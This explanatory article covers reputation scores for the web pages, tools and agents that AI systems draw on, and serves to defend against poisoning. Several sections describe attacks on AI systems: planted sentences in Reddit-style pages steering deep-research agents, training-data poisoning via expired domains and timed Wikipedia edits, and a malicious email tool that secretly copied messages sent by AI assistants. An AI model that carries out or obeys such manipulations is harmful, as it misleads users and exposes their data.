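# Reputation scores for the information sources that AI systems rely on

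## What a reputation score is and where AI systems use one

A reputation score is a number that summarises how a source of information has behaved, so that a person or a machine can decide how far to rely on it. Most people know such scores from online marketplaces, where buyers rate sellers. AI systems also have to judge their sources, but on a larger scale. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, learns from web pages that its developers did not write. Once in use, it often reads more pages, calls outside software and takes messages from other programs. Some of this material is wrong, and some people plant material to mislead.

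A *source* is whatever carries the score: a website, one section of a website, an author, an account, a software tool or another AI agent. Its *reliability* is the true share of its checkable statements or actions that are correct. Nobody can check them all, so a system keeps a running estimate of that share, called the *reputation score*, based on those it has checked. The vocabulary comes from older work on online trust. *Trust and Reputation Systems*, a 2007 tutorial by Jøsang, treats trust as one party's estimate of another's reliability, and reputation as a collective measure built from many parties' ratings. Jøsang adds that trust always has a scope. A newspaper can be excellent on local elections and poor on vaccines, and a single score for the whole newspaper hides the difference.

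A reputation score should be kept separate from its *confidence*, meaning the amount of evidence behind it. A score of 0.9 has much higher confidence after ten thousand checks than after ten. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service through which AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used. A newcomer with no ratings gets a score of 0.5 and a confidence of 0, which the designers treat as "no signal". Without the confidence value, the newcomer would look the same as a source that had been wrong half the time.

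*Poisoning* means placing content in a system's training data, search results or feedback to change its behaviour. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reserves the word for interference during training and has separate terms for attacks through web pages that a finished system reads. Work on search-based systems often uses the wider sense, which is more convenient for deciding which sources to rely on.

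Reputation systems are older than language models. In the 1990s eBay began letting buyers and sellers rate each other +1, 0 or −1 after a sale, and showed the running total beside each name. EigenTrust did something similar for peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers exchange files without a central server, by combining the computers' ratings of each other into a single score for each computer. In web search, Google's PageRank treated links as recommendations, and TrustRank later spread trust outwards from sites that people had checked by hand. Researchers now attach scores to the documents, tools and agents that language models draw on. According to Chard and colleagues, earlier reputation systems for web services remained prototypes because too few people supplied ratings, but AI agents use services continuously and can write a rating after each use with little effort.

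### Relevance, popularity and verified identity

Three other properties are easy to measure and tempting to use in place of reliability.

Many AI search systems rank documents only by relevance, measured as how closely their meaning matches the question, so a clinical guideline and a machine-written post on the same illness can rank equally. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, mixed 10 misleading medical documents with 110 ordinary ones and ran ten health questions against the collection. When ranked by similarity, at least one misleading document reached the top five for every question according to their per-question figures, though their text gives nine out of ten. They had written the misleading documents to match the questions, so the result shows what a deliberate attacker can achieve, not how often this happens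 on the open web. Their remedy multiplies similarity by a value set by hand for each type of source, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work down to 0.30 for AI-generated text. These values are initial guesses about a category, and become reputation scores only once they start to change based on a record of behaviour.

Popularity is no better as a substitute. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, members collect "karma", which works as a popularity score. Chard and colleagues had a language model grade three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters. An agent's average grade had almost no correlation with its karma (0.02), and the median karma was 117 among low-graded agents and 116 among high-graded ones. The grades covered qualities such as reasoning and staying on topic, so they measure something broader than factual accuracy. Still, a system that used karma to pick sources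 on Moltbook would have done about as well picking at random.

Verifying a source's identity shows who is speaking, but not whether they can be trusted. Jøsang gives the example of the padlock in a web browser. Banks used to tell customers that it meant a transaction was secure, until fraudsters set up imitation bank sites and browsers displayed the padlock there too. An encrypted connection to a known address can still lead to a thief. Identity does matter to a scoring system, because a record is of little use if its owner can drop it and start again under a new name. But it only lets the system find the right record, which may be good or bad.

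### Where outside information enters an AI system

An AI system gets outside information from its training data, the pages it retrieves, the tools and other agents it works with, and the feedback people give it.

Training data is the largest of these by volume. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text alone. The material includes Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages; pages that the company's own crawler collected between March 2024 and July 2026; licensed and private datasets; and synthetic text from other models. At this scale no one reads the sources individually. The summary mentions scoring only as a means of removing illegal content. NIST warns that scraping a wide range of public sites makes models more vulnerable to poisoning.

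Retrieved pages come in later, while the system is answering. The usual method is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a language model answers using documents fetched for the question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The system converts each question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the model with the question so that it can write an answer. Replacing the collection of passages updates the system's knowledge without retraining the model. The model can also answer from what it learned in training. On one set of questions, it was right 11.8% of the time when none of the fetched passages contained the correct answer.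 The system hardly had to choose between sources when its whole collection was one encyclopedia, but it does when the collection is the open web.

Tools and other agents also supply information. Chard and colleagues describe an agent that assembles data on possible superconductors by querying a public materials database, downloading details of research papers from an aggregator and calling a unit-conversion tool on a volunteer-run server. The database may be stale, the aggregator may have changed its format without notice, and the volunteers may have abandoned the tool. These sources, like retrieved pages, can also carry an attacker's commands hidden in what looks like ordinary content because, as NIST explains, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. A source can therefore do harm without making a false statement, so the definition of reliability has to include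 actions. Cairn's rating guide gives the lowest possible mark, 0.0, to any content that contains instructions for the agent reading it.

Human feedback is the least visible of the four. In a common training method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Anthropic lists preference data among its training material, along with chats that users have rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, within the limits of its terms and the law. The source here is the rater, and a careless or dishonest rater can teach a model bad habits much as a bad web page can teach it false facts.

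A score's usefulness depends heavily on when it is applied. A search system can drop a discredited website before answering the next question. If the site was in a model's training data, it has already influenced the model, and removing that influence exactly requires retraining the model without it.

### The scoring cycle

Scoring is a cycle of five steps: identify the source, collect evidence about it, compute the score, act on the score, and observe the source again. An invented local news site, the *Northgate Courier*, can show how the steps fit together.

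The system first has to define what counts as "the *Courier*". Its reporters' articles and its readers' comments share a web address, but the editors are responsible only for the articles, so the system keeps a separate record for the comments. It then compares twenty checkable statements from the articles, such as election results and road closures, with public records and finds that eighteen are correct.

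The plain average is 0.90. Because twenty checks are not many, the Beta formula, a standard calculation that starts every source at a neutral 0.5, lowers the score to about 0.86. The system stores this score with the number of checks. Later, a user asks when the town bridge will reopen. The *Courier* gives 3 May, while an anonymous post gives a date in April. The system puts more weight on the *Courier*, answers "3 May" and names the paper. When the bridge reopens on 3 May, the record becomes nineteen out of twenty-one, and the score rises to 0.87.

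Computing a score and acting on it are separate steps because the same estimate can justify different decisions. Jøsang illustrates this with an old rope hanging from a third-floor window. A person who refuses to climb down it in a fire drill may well use it in a real fire, although the estimate of its strength has not changed. Similarly, a score of 0.87 may be high enough for a question about a bridge but too low for one about the dose of a drug.

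Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, built a system that runs the cycle automatically. Six sources held Wikipedia documents that the researchers had corrupted to different degrees by replacing correct answers with wrong ones. For each question, the system chose some of the sources, fetched documents, ranked them partly by their sources' scores and wrote an answer. It then raised the scores of the sources behind the answer if the answer was correct and lowered them if it was wrong. On the corrupted material, the system performed 10.7% better than a conventional RAG system, and its advantage grew as it handled more questions. The questions came from a standard set with known answers, but in everyday use the system would often have to depend on reports from users, who do not always know whether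 an answer is right.

Models sometimes ignore the documents they receive and answer from memory. When that happens, Lu and colleagues leave the source's reliability score unchanged, because the answer is no evidence about the source, and lower a separate usefulness score. That seems right. The reliability score is more questionable because it is a running total, so it mixes how good a source is with how often the system has used it. If every document counted equally, a source that was right in 60 of 100 uses would score +20, while a source that was right in all 10 of its uses would score +10. A score that estimated reliability, with confidence reported beside it, would avoid this problem.

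### When the past is a poor guide

Every reputation score rests on the assumption that past behaviour predicts future behaviour. This assumption is often reasonable. A newspaper has much the same editors from one month to the next, and a software tool runs the same code until someone changes it. But the assumption can fail in two ways.

One is that the source changes. Suppose the *Courier* runs out of money and a new owner fills it with machine-written articles, in which only half the checkable statements are correct. After twenty more checks, the full record stands at 29 correct out of 41, and the same formula gives 0.70. The true figure is now 0.50, and the score is too high because it still counts checks from before the sale. Giving old observations less weight makes the score adjust faster, but it also discards evidence about sources that have not changed. Cairn halves the weight of a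 rating every three days, which may suit online tools but would leave a weekly newspaper with hardly any record.

The other failure is harder to deal with, because the source behaves well to gain trust. A good score brings more users, which makes a betrayal more profitable. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported on postmark-mcp, a small program that let AI assistants send email. Fifteen versions worked as advertised, but the next added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The developer used a real name and had a history of legitimate projects, so an identity check would have raised no alarm.

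Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious, but this one had a clean record for two weeks at most. The Hacker News (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and reported the theft before the end of the month, counting 1,643 downloads in total. The developer released fifteen clean versions in that time, which suggests that a count of good releases is weak evidence when they come so close together. It is uncertain whether the developer planned the theft from the start. The package copied the code and name of Postmark's official tool, which suggests a plan, but the developer did not reply to Koi's questions. Ratings from the AI assistants would probably not have exposed the change either, because each email reached its intended recipient and an assistant that rated the tool after every use would have recorded a success each time.

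## Deciding what counts as one source

Before a system can count how often a source has been right, its builder has to decide which statements belong on the same record. One record could cover a whole domain (the registered part of a web address, such as example.com), a section of it, an author, an account or a single page. A broad record collects evidence quickly but mixes good material with bad. Narrow records separate the two, but most of them go a long time without enough evidence for a rating.

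### From whole sites to single pages

In the invented *Northgate Courier*, 18 of the 20 statements checked in articles were correct, which gave a score of 0.86 under the Beta formula. Suppose the system also checks 20 statements in the readers' comments and finds nine correct. A single record for the whole domain would then have 27 correct statements out of 40 and a score of 0.67. That is too low for the articles and too high for the comments, which would score 0.45 on their own.

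Suppose the builder goes further and scores each reporter. Five reporters wrote the articles, and each has four checked statements. The three who made no mistakes score 0.83 and the two who made one mistake each score 0.67, so a single error accounts for the whole difference. Scoring single pages works even less well for news. An article about this morning's road closure has no record when people ask about the closure, and the road has reopened by the time anyone checks the article. Page scores make more sense for pages that stay in use for years, such as reference articles and software manuals.

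Scoring authors or accounts, rather than pages or sites, lets a record follow a person. When a careful reporter moves to an unknown site, the system already has some evidence about their work. But it has to match names across sites, and a publisher can invent a byline. Accounts are easier to match because the platform keeps each one's history, but most post too little to earn a score, and opening a new one is usually free.

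*Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015) describes a Google study that scored websites by the accuracy of facts that software extracted from them. The data covered more than 2 billion pages on 26 million sites, but 74% of the pages yielded fewer than five facts. The researchers had five or more usable facts for about 6% of pages and about 22% of sites. They could therefore score a much larger share of sites than of individual pages, although most sites still had too few usable facts to judge.

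They chose the size of each unit based on how much evidence was available. The system starts with the smallest unit, one type of fact on one page. If that unit holds fewer than five facts, the system merges it into the same type of fact across the site, and if that is still too small, into the site as a whole. A site with two dates of birth, two birthplaces and two genders goes from three units of two facts to one unit of six. Merging cut the average squared error in judging whether facts were true from 0.105 to 0.090. But when the researchers started the system with accuracy estimates based on known facts, merging raised the error slightly, from 0.054 to 0.059. Small units therefore seem worth keeping where good evidence about them already exists.

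This procedure has no level for who wrote the text, so it would merge a newspaper's comments with its articles. A builder can add one, so that when the system has little data on a commenter, it uses the record for all comments on that site instead of the newspaper's own record. Google's search policy on site reputation abuse deals with a related problem, in which outside companies publish pages on an established site to take advantage of its name.

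Many systems use ready-made ratings of whole domains. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) rated 92.2% of the articles in a fact-checking dataset by giving each one its domain's rating from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Coverage can be much lower elsewhere. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared Wikipedia with Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia, using two lists of domain ratings, and neither list covered most of the citations in either encyclopedia. This is probably because encyclopedias cite many kinds of site that news raters have never looked at.

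### Merging addresses and grouping operators

A system can also mistake one source for several. The same page often has more than one address, such as with and without "www", or with a tracking code on the end. A system that treats each address as a separate source divides the evidence about that source's reliability between several scores. Worse, it may count copies of the same page as independent confirmation.

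*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), published by the US broadcaster NPR in October 2026, describes a network of sites that ChatGPT was citing. Aspen Public Radio, Nevada Public Radio and the station WHQR all carried the story on their own domains. The code of each copy contains a canonical link, which gives the address of the original story on NPR's site. A system that follows these links can count the story once and record any error against NPR, whereas a system that counts domains would find three sources in agreement. Author records also need to be merged, because two of the stations link Huo's byline to separate profile pages on their own sites.

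However, a canonical link is only the publisher's own claim, so a dishonest site could name a respected newspaper's address as the original of its own article. The system should merge two addresses only after fetching both pages and finding the same text. It also has to avoid merging too much, since thousands of unrelated people may publish under one domain on a blog-hosting service.

The network in the NPR story requires grouping on a larger scale. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) summarises the findings. The security firm VisionHeight linked 37 sites that posed as local news. When NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the US House of Representatives, 19 responses, about half, cited at least one article from the network. One of the sites, the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, described itself as reporting on southwest Michigan, but all 16 stories it had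 published were about the same Democratic candidate.

The *Beacon*'s 16 stories would have provided little evidence for a score of its own. Scoring the 37 sites as one source provides much more evidence, and a deception on one site counts against the rest. NPR could not find out who ran the sites, but a system can group sites without knowing the operator's name if it has good reason to think they share one. Grouping also reveals a kind of deception that fact-checking may miss, since a site could describe a candidate's published plans accurately and still mislead readers by posing as a local newspaper. The pro-Russian Pravda network similarly spreads its material over many domains.

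Anything a stranger can copy onto a page, such as a phone number, is weak evidence that two sites are under common control. Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, came across a fictional website for a multinational oil storage company that listed the phone numbers of a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service near Dallas and a doctor's office. A rule that grouped sites by phone number would have put these three real businesses on the same record as the fake one, and an attacker could exploit such a rule to lower a rival's score. An owner's announcement is much better evidence. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, report that the company Brown Brothers Media put out a press release when it bought the site DMNews.

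Even when sites are correctly grouped, each should keep its own record, because one publisher may own both a careful trade journal and a careless gossip site. It seems best to use the group's record as the starting value for a new or little-checked site, then rely increasingly on the site's own record as evidence comes in.

### A trusted domain can carry an untrusted paragraph

Large public platforms such as Reddit and Wikipedia are the hardest case for domain scores, because they hold a great deal of accurate and useful text but almost anyone can add to it. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines how this openness affects deep-research agents, programs that break a question into many web searches and write a report with citations.

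Researchers at Cornell Tech put 176 questions to three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions covered 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription, choosing antivirus software and finding a restaurant. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses the systems retrieved held user-generated content (text that the public can add), and more than half of those addresses were on Reddit.

STORM retrieved 163 public pages for two or more questions on the same topic, Co-STORM retrieved 54, and OmniThink retrieved 40. Each system had at least one such page in 10 or more of the 11 topics, and OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products. On these topics, an agent that runs dozens of searches often ends up on a few pages that a stranger can write on, even though it appears to consult widely.

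Zhang and colleagues then measured the effect of one short insertion. Their software intercepted the search results before they reached the agent and added a sentence promoting an invented product or business to the extract from one often-retrieved page. They did not change anything on the live web.

| System | Runs in which the sentence reached the agent | Reports that mentioned the invented name | Mentions as a share of runs the sentence reached |
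|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

Longer pages gave little protection against planted text. In a second test, the agents read whole discussion threads, and the researchers added a passage to three pages per topic. The passages made up at most 4% of the text the agents retrieved, yet 30% to 53% of the runs they reached produced a report with the invented name. None of the three systems filtered the text within a page, so an agent that accepted an address took in everything on the page.

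These rates come from conditions that favour an attacker. The researchers chose topics where public advice is common, and picked the target pages from earlier runs of the same questions. Moderators had no chance to delete anything. All three systems also wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might be harder to mislead. The rates also varied by topic. An invented roadside assistance company got into most of the reports it could have reached, while an invented cryptocurrency investment got into at most 30%.

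The researchers could not run the attack on commercial systems without publishing false material, so they only counted citations there. Public platforms supplied 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research. Systems can evidently write reports that cite these platforms very little, although citations do not show what else a system read. After an early version of the study came out, moderators of forums on medical supplements said that people were already trying the attack on their forums. The researchers then tested 460 questions about supplements on Co-STORM, and 10% of the reports mentioned a compound that does not exist.

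They then examined defences at three points. The bluntest was to block eight domains: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. Blocking stops the attack on those sites. In Co-STORM, the only system they tried it on, the mean quality score barely fell, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. But a language model did the grading, and the researchers warn that its marks mostly reflect how well the report is written. Each report drew on an average of 10.2 addresses, down from 12.5, because Co-STORM did not search for replacements. Along with the planted text, the block removed legitimate expertise, such as the experience of people who had cancelled the same subscription. It would also miss any public forum not on the list.

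A second defence screens the text before the agent uses it. Some filters flag text that a language model predicts poorly, because older attacks often relied on garbled strings of words. Here the planted extracts were slightly more fluent than the genuine ones, so removing hard-to-predict text would have discarded real people's comments and kept the advertisement. The researchers also considered having a language model judge every extract from a public platform. They estimated that this would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, but did not measure how much planted text it would catch.

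The last defence compares the finished report with one written without the planted text. The two were very similar, scoring 0.86 for Co-STORM, compared with 0.72 between clean reports on the same topic. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such checks do not work. The comparison is not quite fair, because the clean reports answered different questions and would differ anyway. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. Even so, a check on overall similarity would be unlikely to find one added recommendation, because it changes so little of a long report.

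All this suggests giving public contributions on any site a record separate from the host's, as with the *Courier*'s comments. The study did not test that, but a new commenter's text would at least count as unrated rather than inherit the site's good reputation.

The same problem arises in training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They simulated planted comments on those pages and applied the text extraction and filters behind Dolma 3, an open training collection. They estimated that 0.13% of crawled documents could carry a planted comment into the training data, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. The estimate assumes that an attacker comments on every page that allows it and that moderators remove nothing.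 The filters judge each page's extracted text as a whole, so a comment can pass because of the quality of the article above it.

### When a source changes under the same name

Even if a builder defines each source well, a reputation score can end up describing a domain's previous holder, because domain names are rented. If the holder stops paying, anyone can take over the name and inherit the score attached to it.

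Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could cheaply poison image datasets by buying expired domains. Many of these datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh, so whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users receive from it. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The researchers trained a model on a local copy in which they had replaced 1,000 images, and in 60% of attempts it misclassified the picture they had targeted. They also bought some expired domains, served no images from them, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

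Researchers searched two datasets for domains where both the images and the owner had changed, and found no signs that anyone had taken over a domain and tampered with its images. They looked for both changes because either one alone is weak evidence. In LAION-400M, 4.2 million of 5.6 million domains hosted at least one image that had changed since the dataset came out, usually for innocent reasons such as resizing. A lapsed registration can also mislead, since the old owner sometimes renews late.

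A change can also be very brief. Wikipedia's editors remove most vandalism quickly, but many training sets use copies of the encyclopedia made on a known schedule. A bad edit that is live when the copy is made stays in it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, ignoring limits on how fast one person can edit. They proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy back until editors had reviewed recent changes. A one-day delay would let editors catch about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% after five minutes.

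Some of the weaknesses have since been fixed. Six image datasets now publish hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents that let users detect changes, and the most popular download tool has an option to check them. However, three large datasets released after the study's first version had no hashes. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, still lists both attacks as practical threats and describes Wikipedia's copies as being made at known times.

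A site's contents can also change without its name expiring. In *Someone Has Brought Cambridge Analytica Back as a Zombie Slop Farm*, Harrison Dupré (2026) found AI-written articles at CambridgeAnalytica.org, an address that echoes the name of the political consultancy. Brown Brothers Media bought publications about space travel, parenting and business that were still operating, and filled them with thousands of AI-generated articles a month. Less than two weeks later, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that the company had halted publication after the investigation.

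When a site changes owner, the safest response is to start a new record and keep the old one for the old articles. This disadvantages an honest buyer, who has to earn a score again. As a compromise, the system could carry the old score over with much lower confidence and check the site more often for a few months.

### What hashes, signatures and labels can prove

A hash check takes little effort and shows whether an item has changed. When the maintainer of a dataset adds an item *x*, they publish its hash, H(*x*). Later a user downloads *x*′ from the same address, computes H(*x*′) and discards the item if the two hashes differ. With a secure hash function, an attacker has no practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The same check would have shown that the email tool postmark-mcp had changed when its developer added the line that copied users' messages.

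A hash check can show that a file has changed, but not whether the change was malicious. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, Carlini and colleagues found 2.9 million still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably harmless. Looser hashes ignore small changes, but an attacker can design an image to fool them. If a page was already false when the maintainer computed its hash, it will pass the check as long as it stays the same. For general crawls of the web, the NSA points out, there is no trusted original to compute a hash from.

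Signatures also show who supplied or changed the data. NSA advises developers to sign the original data, to have each person who revises it sign the revision, and to keep the history in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. This gives the data a *provenance*, a record of where it came from and what has happened to it since. When a poisoned item turns up, the developer can trace it to its supplier and find everything else that supplier sent. But a signature, like the padlock in a browser, is not evidence that the content is true, and NSA makes the same point about content credentials, the signed labels that some publishers attach to images and other media.

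An AI system tends to lose the source label when it summarises. Suppose an agent reads in the *Courier* that the town bridge will reopen on 3 May and stores "the bridge reopens on 3 May" in its memory. A month later it finds the note with no source attached, and may treat it as something it established itself. Co-STORM shows how easily this happens with planted text. Once one of its agents cites a passage, the passage enters the system's store of findings, and every later stage can draw on it.

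A more useful label would record the address, the part of the page, the account that wrote the text, the date of retrieval and the hash. It should stay attached to each claim, not just to the summary. Otherwise a summary that combines the *Courier* with an anonymous post gives the post the newspaper's standing. Ordinary software should keep track of the labels, because a language model that writes its own citations can attach a claim to the wrong source. Once the *Courier*'s sale is known, the system can use the labels to find and recheck every note taken from the newspaper since the sale.

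Labels matter most when the wording changes. Developers increasingly have one model rewrite web pages as training text for another, and Graf and colleagues found that about two-thirds of planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived the rewriting. The rewritten text no longer matches the hash of the original page, so the claim can be traced to the comment it came from only if the developer has kept a label with it.

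## Collecting evidence from human judgements

Once a system has a record for each source, it needs evidence to put in it. Existing human judgements are often the easiest evidence to obtain. Professional raters and volunteers have assessed tens of thousands of websites, and a system can use their ratings. But careful assessment is slow, so most of the web is unrated, and researchers have developed ways to use a few judgements to estimate ratings for many other sites.

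### How NewsGuard scores a website

NewsGuard, an American company, has employed journalists to rate news and information websites since 2018. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, updated in April 2026, sets out nine criteria worth 100 points in total.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish a significant amount of false or seriously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
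| Corrects errors openly and regularly | 12.5 |
| Keeps news and opinion apart | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge and their conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its authors, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard passes or fails a site on each criterion, with no partial points. A site gets the points for any criterion that does not apply to it, such as the advertising criterion if it carries no ads. NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60. It describes but does not score satire sites and platforms that mainly host users' posts, so its ratings cannot help an AI system judge a planted forum comment.

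The score measures good practice more than accuracy. Suppose the *Northgate Courier* has published no corrections for a year, does not name its owner and leaves its articles unsigned. It loses 25 points and scores 75, although 90% of its checked statements were correct. A site that regularly publishes serious falsehoods fails the first criterion, and NewsGuard lists that failure as one of the reasons for failing the second, so the site loses 40 points. If it passes everything else, it scores 60 and NewsGuard still describes it as "credible with exceptions". Before using these scores to estimate reliability, a builder should check some statements from sites at each score level to find out what share is correct.

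One NewsGuard analyst examines the site and drafts a "Nutrition Label", which explains the verdict on each criterion. If the site seems likely to fail any of them, the analyst contacts the publisher before publication and includes any reply in the label. At least one senior editor and both chief executives then review the label. A publisher who still disagrees can send a complaint, which NewsGuard publishes and links from the label. NewsGuard decides whether to change the rating. More than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. NewsGuard admits one weakness in the criteria, which is that a careful news site in a dangerous country loses five points if it withholds its reporters' names to protect them.

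According to NewsGuard's *FAQ*, the company has about 50 analysts and aims to review every rating at least once a year, or sooner if a site changes its owner or practices. By June 2026, it had rated more than 36,000 sources and judged about 12,000 reliable (NewsGuard, 2026). To review all 36,000 in a year, each analyst would have to review about three every working day, so many reviews are probably brief. A system should store the date of the last review with the score, because the rating may be months out of date.

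The 12,000 are a third of the sources rated, but this fraction is a poor guide to the web as a whole because of how NewsGuard chooses sites. NewsGuard starts with the sites that account for 95% of online engagement with news in nine countries. It then adds others, including new sites that suddenly attract attention with false stories.

### NewsGuard's ratings in AI products

In May 2026 NewsGuard (2026) upgraded its paid browser extension to show scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini cite. When ChatGPT cited the Russian state news agency TASS on Ukrainian border crossings, for example, the extension showed TASS's score of 15 out of 100. The extension adds scores after the chatbot has written its answer, so it can warn the reader but does not change which sources the chatbot uses.

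The company's own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, followed in June. It answers only from the roughly 12,000 sources with a passing rating, so here the score determines what the system can read. NewsGuard also promised to share revenue equally with the publishers the chatbot cites, and to give some marketing partners half the subscription fees from readers they bring in. NewsGuard takes no fees from the sites it rates, which removes one obvious conflict of interest. But its ratings now help determine which publishers can earn money from its chatbot, and some of the sites it rates are its business partners.

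There is much less evidence that AI developers have built the ratings into their own products. NewsGuard includes AI companies among its licensees but does not name them in its FAQ. According to Wikipedia, Microsoft licensed NewsGuard's products for a new version of the Bing search engine. A licence does not show how much weight the developer gives the scores, or whether they affect which pages a model reads.

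### Wikipedia's list of perennial sources

Volunteer editors of the English Wikipedia also rate sources, but through public discussion. They record the results in a list of "perennial" sources, those that editors repeatedly debate. The counts below, for March 2023, come from *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024).

| Category | What it means for editors | Domains |
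|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Normally usable within its areas of expertise | 184 |
| No consensus | Editors judge each use separately | 137 |
| Generally unreliable | Normally avoided, and never used for facts about living people | 178 |
| Deprecated | Editors generally may not cite it | 125 |
| Blacklisted | Software blocks links to it | 569 |

Almost three quarters of these domains are in the bottom three categories, because editors rarely need to debate an obviously good source. According to Wikipedia's list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, a missing source may be excellent, or so poor that nobody ever defended it. A system should therefore treat an unlisted source as having no evidence for or against it.

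A source normally needs two significant discussions or one formal request for comment, a debate among editors that ends with a written closing statement, to enter the list. Any editor can reopen a decision by presenting new evidence or arguments or showing that circumstances have changed. Restarting the debate soon after a clear result may count as disruption, and only a newer request for comment can overturn an earlier one that is still up to date. If nobody has discussed a source on the relevant noticeboard for four calendar years, editors mark its entry as stale but normally keep applying the old verdict.

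The list often gives one source several ratings. Editors have reached no consensus on Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency for general topics, but consider it generally unreliable on controversial ones. They rate the technology site CNET as generally reliable until October 2020, when it changed owner; uncertain for the next two years; and generally unreliable from November 2022, when it started publishing AI-generated articles. The CNET ratings are a working example of giving a site a new record after a sale while keeping the old one for older articles.

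Deprecation discourages Wikipedia editors from citing a source but does not ban it outright. Editors first applied it in 2017, to the British newspaper the *Daily Mail*. Wikipedia's deprecated sources page lists three usual effects: editors should generally not cite the source, a program removes links to it added by unregistered users and accounts less than a week old, and more established editors see a warning they can dismiss. Editors may still cite the source for its own views, and they are supposed to review old citations one by one.

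Blacklisting blocks links to a source, usually because of spam. In 2025 Wikipedia editors blacklisted the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, over evidence that it planned to expose editors' identities. They also deprecated it over separate complaints about its accuracy. A builder who treated the five categories as a five-step scale of accuracy would therefore misinterpret blacklisting, the last category.

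Wikipedia's list of source ratings seems to affect what editors cite. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung et al., 2023) found that by March 2022, the share of articles with at least one deprecated or blacklisted source had fallen to about a fifth of its level before the list began in 2018. The share citing sites on three outside lists of unreliable sources hardly changed over the same period, so a general improvement in sourcing is an unlikely explanation. The list's reach is limited, though. *What did Elon change?* found that sources rated generally reliable supplied only 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations, and those rated generally unreliable supplied 2.9%.

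### What agreement between raters can show

If several groups of raters independently reach similar verdicts on the same sites, their ratings are at least not arbitrary. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets, ranging from 60 domains rated by professional fact-checkers to 8,178 rated by NewsGuard. Most raters put sites in a similar order. The correlations between sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means that two sets rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

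The five sets of ratings agreed much less on which sites would pass a given cut-off. On a common scale from 0 to 1, Fox News scored 0.57 from NewsGuard, 0.58 from Media Bias/Fact Check, 0.61 from Ad Fontes Media, 0.50 from a set compiled by Lasser and colleagues, and 0.48 from the fact-checkers. These scores are close, but a system that accepted only sites above 0.60 would include Fox News if it used Ad Fontes Media's ratings and exclude it if it used any of the others. The same cut-off would exclude 80% of the domains rated by the fact-checkers but 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media, partly because the fact-checkers had rated mostly poor sites and Ad Fontes mostly good ones.

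*Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem from an audit of NewsGuard's ratings from 2019 to 2024. A few outlets with very large audiences, including the American site Breitbart and the German tabloid *Bild*, score close to the 60-point line, so a small change in one of their scores can greatly change how much of what people read appears unreliable. In their institute's summary, *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* (Complexity Science Hub), the researchers recommend using the full score where possible, which is good advice for AI systems too.

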